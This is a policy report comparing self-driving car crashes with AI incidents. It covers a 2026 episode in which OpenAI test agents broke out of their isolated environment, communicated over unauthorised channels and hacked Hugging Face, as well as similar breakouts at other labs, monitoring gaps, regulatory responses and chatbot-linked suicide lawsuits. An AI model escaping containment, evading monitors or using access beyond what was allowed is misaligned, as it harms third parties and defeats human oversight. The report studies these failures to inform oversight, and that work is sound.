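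Self-driving companies had less reason to police one another. Waymo kept testing and growing after Uber stopped, and many people in Pittsburgh blamed Uber alone. The national polls support Bhardwaj's argument better because they show a loss of trust in the whole technology, but Uber's competitors still expanded. AI companies will probably police one another only if customers or governments punish all of them for one company's failure.

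Sceptics doubt that people would learn the right lesson from a disaster. According to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a successful warning shot must, among other things, come early enough, make a strong and sudden impression, and surprise people. They must also blame AI for it and turn against further development instead of calling for more AI, and a workable policy must be ready. The essay points out that Covid-19 killed between 15 and 35 million people and that governments have still done little to prepare for another pandemic.

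The Tempe crash would have met several of these conditions. It was sudden, it came early, and the public could see that a self-driving car had killed someone. But most developers and many politicians concluded that the technology needed more work, which meant more testing. That was defensible because the cars might eventually save lives. After a disaster involving advanced AI, companies may similarly argue that they need to build better AI faster.

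*Will there be warning shots?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might then say that the danger came from the wrong people having AI, and that they must rush to build a model that can defend against pandemics. The July incident gave this worry some support. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told *Fortune* that the guardrails on closed models had got in the way of legitimate security work, so defenders needed open models without restrictions. The problem was real, but his solution would make powerful AI easier to use.

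Other writers object to waiting for a disaster. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that people will recognise a warning only if they already understand what it would mean. *Warning shots* argues that reform may not need a catastrophe, because concern about AI has grown quickly in 2026 and job losses could also create political pressure. Both arguments are consistent with Kingdon's theory, in which much of the work of reform happens before the policy window opens.

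Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot who advised NHTSA, compared self-driving software with language models in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). She argued that automation replaces some of a driver's mistakes with programmers' mistakes, and that both kinds of system make statistical guesses that can fail in ways that are hard to predict. Her comparison is mainly technical, so it gives more reason to expect accidents than to expect reform after them.

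Philip Koopman doubts that voluntary rules restrain companies and is closer to the sceptics on reform. His book *Embodied AI Safety* (2025) extends the lessons of self-driving cars to other physical machines that use AI. This is a smaller extrapolation than applying them to a chatbot or a coding agent.

There are good reasons to be careful about applying the lessons of self-driving car crashes to frontier AI. A car crash has a time, a place and usually a victim, and the NTSB can send investigators to the scene. AI incidents are often harder to define. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations differ in how they define, classify and report them, which makes it hard to compare cases and learn from them. Regulators can also compare a self-driving car with a human driver, but they have no such obvious standard for a general-purpose model.

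The difference in scale matters even more. The Tempe crash killed one person, and the industry had years to improve its testing afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a sufficiently capable AI could do irreversible harm before anyone had time to learn from it. If they are right, the car industry's way of learning would be far too slow. The comparison would still be useful for studying the smaller incidents that come first, because AI companies also have to supervise systems that mostly work, decide what to disclose, and choose between fixing a fault and meeting a launch date.

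The theories and the experience with cars suggest several predictions that the AI cases can test:

- The company responsible for an incident changes its practices within months. Its competitors change less, unless customers or governments put pressure on them.
- Companies correct the specific fault but keep to their launch schedules. A long, industry-wide pause would count against this.
- New laws come mainly from proposals that people had drafted before the incident.
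- Harm to an identifiable victim brings a faster response than wider harm with a disputed cause.
- Companies or officials use the incident as an argument for building more capable AI. The sceptics are wrong if it leads mainly to limits on development.
- Where no outside body can investigate, competitors learn little beyond what the company publishes, and similar failures recur elsewhere.

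## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident and the response to it

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody was physically hurt. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the models obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

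OpenAI acknowledged its role faster than Cruise had. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models on 20 July and told the public the next day. In that statement and later updates, OpenAI (2026) said that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review and that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping.

Over the next three months OpenAI paused training twice, published a long account of what had gone wrong and let outsiders examine part of it. It also kept finding incidents. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

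### The warnings OpenAI missed

The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own using software tools. OpenAI's staff first saw agents breaking the rules of their tests almost eight weeks before the company stopped the agents. The dates below come from Sabin and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published on 26 August alongside a technical report.

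| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message channel that nobody had authorised, and agents reaching the internet without permission | An internal team saw this, but testing went on |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the channel | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
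| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage | The security team opened an incident, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and let testing resume |
| 19 July | Another security alert | OpenAI began stopping the tests and investigating |

The break-in happened between the last two dates. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although colleagues had seen some of it in May. Diane Vaughan found that information was scattered in the same way at NASA.

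The on-call staff in June may not have known about the earlier sighting either, and security teams see many alerts that turn out to be harmless. But they had traced this one to agents using the channel to move through the company's network, and stopping one test for a day would have been far less disruptive than the pauses that followed. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The post published with it says "should have", which seems the fairer description of the decision on 27 June.

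The tests also ran with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products, because a company that wants to know the worst a model can do has to test it without some of the usual restrictions. Something else then has to contain the model, and OpenAI relied on the isolated environment. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs with a system that reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it had not switched that system on for these tests.

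OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked computer infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Testing without them was similar to Uber's mistake of disabling Volvo's emergency braking during self-driving tests.

OpenAI also knew that its tests could miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) came out on 20 July, the day before the company disclosed its part in the break-in. It describes an earlier case in which staff trying out a model built for very long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model.

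### Two pauses in training

Right after the incident, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it reviewed each run before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained at a smaller scale and checked its safeguards.

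OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the slowdown was not a pause on all research, training or products. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) described it as a two-week pause in model testing and reported that OpenAI did not reply when asked when it had begun. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) puts the start in late July.

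OpenAI had a second reason to slow down, so the start date helps show what caused the pause. Astra, an unreleased model that the company says had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This internal policy already committed the company to pausing development at that level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

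But OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on 7 August. If Kahn's date is right, the pause had begun by then, so the break-in probably prompted it, though early signs about Astra may have contributed. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI had already made such pauses company policy in its Preparedness Framework, which may have made this one easier to order.

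OpenAI also now requires monitoring for every reinforcement learning run and test in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

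Under a rule like this, the staff on duty on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the test continue, whereas at the time they seem to have needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. In its account of 26 August, the company also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

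On 20 September an agent under test again reached the internet without permission. According to Kahn, this was the first such case OpenAI had reported since announcing its improvements. In an account published on 25 September, the company blamed a gap in its network controls and said it was again pausing the training of its most advanced models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company added that it expected to have to pause again as AI develops.

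OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, six days after announcing the second pause, and announced the resumption on 23 October. The company says it had barred internet access and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed.

Uber stayed off public roads for nine months after the Tempe crash, while OpenAI restarted after six days. Six days may have been long enough to close a gap in a network, since engineers can change software faster than they can rebuild a testing programme. But OpenAI both set the conditions for restarting and decided that it had met them.

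OpenAI seems to have remained among the leading AI developers despite the pauses. By 17 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model it had held back. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reported that Astra roughly tied with Anthropic's best public model on an index that combines many benchmarks.

### What outsiders could confirm

OpenAI announced measures already in force alongside work it had only started. In August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" its new security requirements, and that many Astra workloads would stay paused until they met those requirements. The table separates the company's statements from other evidence.

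| Measure | What OpenAI said | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation of test environments | Partly in place by 18 August | The September incident exposed a gap |
| Wider monitoring | Compulsory for the most capable models when they use tools | Outside reviewers found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of actions, and have not checked the repair |
| A 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm | In force by 18 August | Only the company's word |
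| No internet access during frontier training | In place when training resumed on 1 October | Only the company's word |
| Fully automatic shutdown in severe cases | A long-term goal | Not yet built |

The reviewers in the second row were METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They announced their findings on 22 October, after a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Reuters reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards.

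OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have caught the agents and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company had improved its monitors during the investigation, when it knew what the agents had done. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash with its new software had the same weakness. OpenAI accepts that future incidents may not resemble this one. The September incident was therefore a harder test of its safeguards, which did not prevent it.

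METR and Redwood had already examined the July incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. It also says that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions.

During a short visit, METR found that about 700 agents had taken part directly in the attack. Before the review, people had believed that only one or two were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

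But OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May, June and early July came before that week, and the alert that stopped the tests came after it. The reviewers could therefore say a good deal about the models but much less about the people supervising them. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own 37-page report for information about the decision on 27 June.

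*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on that report, criticizes it for quoting almost none of the agents' reasoning and none of the employees'. OpenAI's shorter post does quote the agents. The employees' reasoning is the more serious omission, because the most useful findings about Uber concerned choices its managers made months before the crash.

OpenAI has been fairly open about later discoveries, but it has not confirmed everything outsiders have found. Kahn reports that OpenAI acknowledged dozens more incidents, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia, and that in some of them its agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users. Transluce, an independent research firm, said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. It also found evidence of a possible attempt on a cryptocurrency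 exchange on 19 and 20 September.

### The same problem at other companies

Anthropic and Meta said within weeks that their models had also broken into real systems during pre-release tests, as Sabin notes. In September, The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported a case at Google too.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. It judged that the models' behaviour had also contributed, because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

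Competitors can quickly check whether that explanation applies to them. An AI company can check whether its test environments are cut off from the internet without knowing why another company's model tried to get out, just as other self-driving developers could check their crews after Tempe.

According to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026), METR and others have said that companies contributed to these incidents by deliberately lowering their guardrails during tests. If so, a common way of testing was partly at fault, and other companies had reason to check their own tests for the same problem. The timing of the disclosures suggests that OpenAI's admission may have prompted them to check, but they might have found the intrusions anyway.

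Some people wanted the whole industry to slow down. Fortune reports that after the break-in, several leading safety experts signed a public letter calling for coordinated "pacing" between countries, apparently meaning the United States and China. OpenAI used the same word for its own two-week pause and wrote that it would pace its models' capabilities when its safeguards needed to catch up.

A company that pauses alone loses time and money while its competitors keep working. OpenAI said its security work had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It evidently managed two short pauses, but a pause as long as Uber's would be much harder to justify to investors unless other developers also stopped.

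### State, European and federal responses

California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. But state officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

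Two more state laws, in New York and Illinois, take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act will give developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's law is similar, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

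A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI went public one day after it realised its models were responsible. A reporting law could have helped more in May or June, but only if it had covered what OpenAI's staff saw then.

The White House reacted cautiously. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, was briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to a news report that Congressman Ted Lieu's office reposted as *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. In November, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) described the White House's opposition to regulating AI as "steadfast".

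The administration had nevertheless acted against one company a few weeks before the break-in. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Arizona had also acted against only one company, Uber, after the Tempe crash.

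Members of Congress had several proposals ready or nearly ready when the news broke. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) describes a bill introduced by 25 June. On 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its role, a senator introduced another bill, on tracking AI security and safety incidents. AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors for the senator's bill.

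The best-known proposal came two days later. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House. Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says that it would do three things:

- require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down
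- let the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials, order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm
- require companies to report incidents and preserve the records needed to investigate them

The first two would probably not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI could stop its tests and began doing so once it understood the danger. Its staff had failed to see how serious the warnings were, and the government knew even less than they did. The bill's reporting and record-keeping duties come closer to addressing that failure, although Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) led with the power to shut models down. That power could still matter if a company refused to stop or lost control of a model altogether.

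Congress then slowed down. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, a small bipartisan group was negotiating a safety bill. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) attributes that effort largely to a resignation at Anthropic, so the break-in was not the only event pushing lawmakers to act.

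A federal law could also remove some of the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill analysed in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, would replace state requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting with federal ones. Its sponsor lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would override. One national system would be simpler for companies and might catch incidents in states that have no law. But the commentary warns that courts might strike down the federal rules, which could leave the country without either set.

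Lawmakers made more proposals in November. A bipartisan bill would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Three House members published outlines of a SAFE AI Act, which would make companies publish and enforce safety frameworks and pay civil penalties for violations. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety on 19 November, citing the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as one reason.

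State law enforcement moved sooner. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other attorneys general asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

### GovAI's seven proposals

GovAI published its brief on 18 September, two days before OpenAI's next incident. It argues that existing rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports AI incidents, investigates them independently or uses them to improve safety elsewhere. The public had learned of the recent cases from the AI companies, companies that the agents had broken into, researchers and government testers. The table compares the brief's seven proposals with what happened at OpenAI, and its second column is this report's own assessment.

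| Proposal | How it bears on OpenAI's incidents |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Might have covered what staff saw in May and June |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The break-in happened during an internal test |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI chose its reviewers and limited the dates they examined |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery that its models were responsible |
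| Specify what data developers must keep | Repairs in early July cleared messages that the agents had left |
| Try out a safe harbour, meaning some legal protection, for early and candid reports | Might have made it less risky to report the first warnings |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons | The August fixes did not prevent the September incident |

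The proposal on near misses would change the most and is also the hardest to write into law. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI (2025)* defines a near miss as an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. It also notes that, as of July 2025, "AI incident" had no agreed definition.

The definition is too broad if taken literally. Agents under test often try things they should not, and if companies had to report every attempt, the few serious cases would be hard to find. NHTSA's crash reporting, by contrast, is too narrow because it does not cover near misses such as Waymo's school bus violations.

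OpenAI's new monitoring suggests a workable threshold for mandatory reporting. The company separates likely breaches of a critical security boundary from lesser concerns, and gives its staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A regulator could require a report whenever staff can't do so in that time. Companies could define critical boundaries narrowly to avoid filing reports, so the regulator would need to set a minimum definition.

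Companies could report lesser events through a voluntary system. In 2024 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed combining compulsory reports from companies with voluntary ones and reports from the public. Regulators would have to be careful when comparing companies' totals, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more near misses than one that barely monitors them. Penalising the company that reports the most would encourage the others to stop looking for near misses.

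### Who would investigate

The NTSB is a close model for the independent investigation GovAI called for. CSET had also proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. Such an agency could have asked OpenAI's on-call staff why they let the test continue on 27 June, and could have looked beyond a single week in July without the company's permission.

An investigator would still depend on the companies for help, as the NTSB did with Tesla, and would need engineers who understood the developer's systems. Some evidence would be dangerous to publish, because explaining how a model broke into a computer system could help someone else do the same. The investigator could keep those details confidential and still publish its findings on staffing, supervision and missed warnings.

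Investigating quickly enough would be a harder problem. The NTSB took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash, whereas OpenAI paused and restarted training twice in about ten weeks. METR published its findings less than seven weeks after the events it examined. An investigator of AI incidents would probably have to issue early recommendations within weeks and a fuller report on the company's decisions later.

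### Objections to new rules

Johnson reported that at a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December, Republicans and industry groups argued against hurrying to regulate. Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, wanted to find out where existing laws fall short before writing new ones. He also asked what use a regulation would be if it took two or three years to write and the technology had changed completely by then.

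That objection is strong against rules that prescribe particular technical safeguards but weaker against a duty to report, which can stay the same while the technology changes. NHTSA's 2021 crash reporting order, for example, covers cars that did not exist when the agency wrote it. But NHTSA could use powers that Congress had given it long before, and no federal agency has comparable authority over AI developers.

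Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, told the committee that people had designed the test environments, set the objectives and supervised the runs. He argued that the law can require those people to take reasonable care, and that bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission should use their existing powers. He is right that calling a model "rogue" can distract from human decisions, and the warnings OpenAI missed are evidence for his point. But a court or regulator must know what a company's staff saw and decided before it can judge whether the company took reasonable care, and an independent investigation is one of the better ways to find out.

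Criminal law may not fit these cases well, because the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a specific intent to gain access without authorisation, and in many of the reported cases no person had asked an agent to break in. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has suggested amending the Act to make developers criminally liable when their agents hack someone. That would give companies a strong reason to contain their models, but also give employees a reason to stay silent about near misses, the behaviour GovAI's safe harbour is meant to prevent.

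Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another non-profit, asked Congress to require companies to test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release, report serious incidents, and give independent evaluators access. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of hacking abilities, so a law that required more of these tests would also need to require companies to contain the models during testing.

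## Deaths linked to chatbots and what AI companies changed

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, but by then several families had sued over deaths they blamed on chatbots. Two of these cases concern teenagers who died by suicide. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, used OpenAI's ChatGPT.

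According to a review of the court records, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. The families' claims about the chatbots' part in these deaths therefore remain allegations. The changes the companies made are easier to establish, and often came within days or weeks of a lawsuit.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

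Setzer died in February 2024. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies (the company behind the app), its two founders, Google and Google's parent company in federal court in Florida. She alleged that the app had caused her son's death. According to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*, she called the company reckless for offering minors lifelike companions without proper safeguards.

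The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all her claims, and that the app was not a product under product liability law. Google added that it had not made or distributed the app.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so she made no finding about why Setzer died. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". She also held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. Her examples of possible defects included the alleged lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems.

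That distinction lets families challenge how a company designed its app without asking a court to judge each thing a character said. But no court tested it further in this case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and on 15 October Garcia dropped the case permanently. Moen found no settlement terms on the docket. Three other families' suits against the company ended the same way that month.

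Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy three days before Garcia dropped her case. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) mentions significant revenue struggles as well as the lawsuits, so it would be wrong to attribute the bankruptcy to the families' lawsuits alone.

### Adam Raine and OpenAI

Raine began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died in April 2025, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes's summary of the complaint. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence.

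The Raines allege that ChatGPT became their son's "confidant and therapist" and encouraged him to harm himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that they also allege OpenAI had technology that could have detected and stopped the conversations. They say the company used it to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If they can prove this, it would matter more for safety practice than any single bad answer, because it concerns the company's decision about which risks to guard against.

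OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that Raine had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI also blamed any harm partly on his "misuse" of ChatGPT and pointed out that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm.

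The 100 referrals could help either side. They suggest that ChatGPT often responded as OpenAI intended, but if it detected danger that many times, the Raines can ask why OpenAI had not designed it to do more than repeat the advice.

The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge coordinated it with 11 others and put them on hold until a new judge took over. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this step and Raine's father opposed it. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question in these lawsuits is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI calls it a "software based service", as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) notes, and the stricter rules of product liability would not apply to a service.

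The growing number of lawsuits is weak evidence of how often chatbots contribute to suicide. OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025. At the world's average suicide rate of roughly nine deaths per 100,000 people a year, tens of thousands of people in a group that size would die by suicide annually even if ChatGPT had no effect. Each case has to be judged on what the conversations contain and what else was happening in the person's life.

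### What the companies changed

The table lists the main changes at the two companies and the events that came shortly before them.

| When | Change | What it followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds pop-ups directing users to a suicide prevention line and tightens limits on content for minors | Garcia's lawsuit, the same day; Setzer had died eight months earlier |
| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls | A lawsuit by two Texas families, three days earlier |
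| Early August 2025 | OpenAI adds reminders to take a break during long sessions | Press reports about users' delusions |
| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls, with alerts to parents about signs of acute distress | The Raine lawsuit and its press coverage, about five weeks earlier |
| October 2025 | OpenAI updates its model to handle distress better, including in long conversations | The Raine lawsuit, two months earlier |
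| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s and introduces age checks | Several lawsuits, a federal inquiry and a new California law |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages and applies stricter settings to those it thinks are minors | The Raine lawsuit; OpenAI announced the plan three weeks after it, on the day of a Senate hearing |

None of these changes came immediately after a death. One reason may be that a chatbot company does not necessarily know when a user has died, whereas Uber knew about the Tempe crash that night. A company learns about the death when it is sued, but a lawsuit also brings publicity. *The New York Times* published a long article about Adam Raine on the day his parents sued. We therefore cannot tell from the dates how much of the effect came from the legal threat and how much from the news coverage.

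The same day, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. This was a serious weakness because people in distress may talk to a chatbot for hours. OpenAI was already paying some attention to long sessions before the lawsuit, when it introduced break reminders, but these are a weak response to safeguards that become less reliable as a conversation continues.

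Outside evidence on whether the changes work is thin:

- **Parental controls:** Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, got around them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account.
- **Character.AI's safeguards:** Kentucky's attorney general alleges that its chatbots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves in 2025. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce that behaviour after the company had added new measures. That is mildly encouraging, but it was one reporter's informal test.
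- **Answers about suicide:** Researchers at RAND, a research institute, tested three leading chatbots and published the results on the day the Raines sued. The study came before most of OpenAI's changes, so it can serve only as a baseline. It also used separate questions, while its lead author, Ryan McBain, told Fortune (2025) that conversations which start as "somewhat innocuous and benign" can develop in various directions.

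OpenAI reported that its October update had cut undesirable answers in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent, based on tests it designed and ran itself. The remaining failures could still affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its about 800 million users had conversations in a given week that showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people, so a safeguard that failed one percent of them would fail about 12,000 people a week.

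Age estimation can mistake a child for an adult or an adult for a child. OpenAI applies the stricter settings when it is unsure and lets adults prove their age. That seems the safer choice, but some adults must hand over personal information to get the normal service. A useful outside test would count both kinds of error.

One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, after OpenAI had made all the changes in the table. His father alleges that the boy expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT in late March and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. No court has tested these claims, and a single case cannot show how often the safeguards work. Focal News quotes Habib's father as saying of the family, "We were not worried," which points to a limit of parental controls, since they help only if parents use them.

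### California's law and the federal inquiry

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet people's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Their operators must:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services
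- remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours
- take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from those minors
- report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, beginning in July 2027

Legislators introduced the bill early in 2025, a few months after Garcia's lawsuit and well before Raine's, which added pressure to pass it. On the day Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from minors, because he thought it might amount to a complete ban for minors. Character.AI announced its own restriction on minors 16 days later, which went further than the new law required.

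SB 243 lets people harmed by a violation sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, which leaves much of the enforcement to families and their lawyers. A published procedure will help them because they can compare it with what the chatbot did. But the law doesn't require an outside test of whether the procedure works.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, opened an inquiry in September 2025, about two weeks after the Raines sued. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and Google's parent, to explain how they tested their companion chatbots and limited the risks to children. These orders can compel companies to provide information, but not to change their products.

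State attorneys general have since become more forceful. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). This may be easier to prove than wrongful death, because a state can show that a statement was misleading without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular suicide. The states also cite the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

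### Why these cases resemble Tesla's

The Uber car that killed a bystander was a prototype, so Uber could take its whole test fleet off the road without withdrawing anything from customers. ChatGPT and Character.AI, like Autopilot, were already on the market, and Setzer and Raine were users. The companies kept selling the chatbots while adding safeguards through software updates, and the pressure to add them came largely through the courts.

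Like Tesla, OpenAI defends itself by pointing to its written rules and repeated warnings. In both cases, the reply is that a company should design against mistakes it can foresee.

But this argument about the user's responsibility is much weaker for chatbots. Tesla's customers were licensed adults who had agreed to supervise a machine, while Raine was a 16-year-old whose distress made his conversations dangerous and may also have impaired his judgment. A rule against discussing self-harm relies on users in distress to follow it, though they are the least able to do so.

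Causation is harder to prove in chatbot deaths than in car crashes. Investigators could work out when Autopilot steered Walter Huang's car out of its lane and how long he had to respond. Chat logs can be just as detailed, but nobody can test whether the person would have survived without the chatbot. That uncertainty helps companies in wrongful-death cases, but it is a poor reason to leave out a safeguard that is easy to add.

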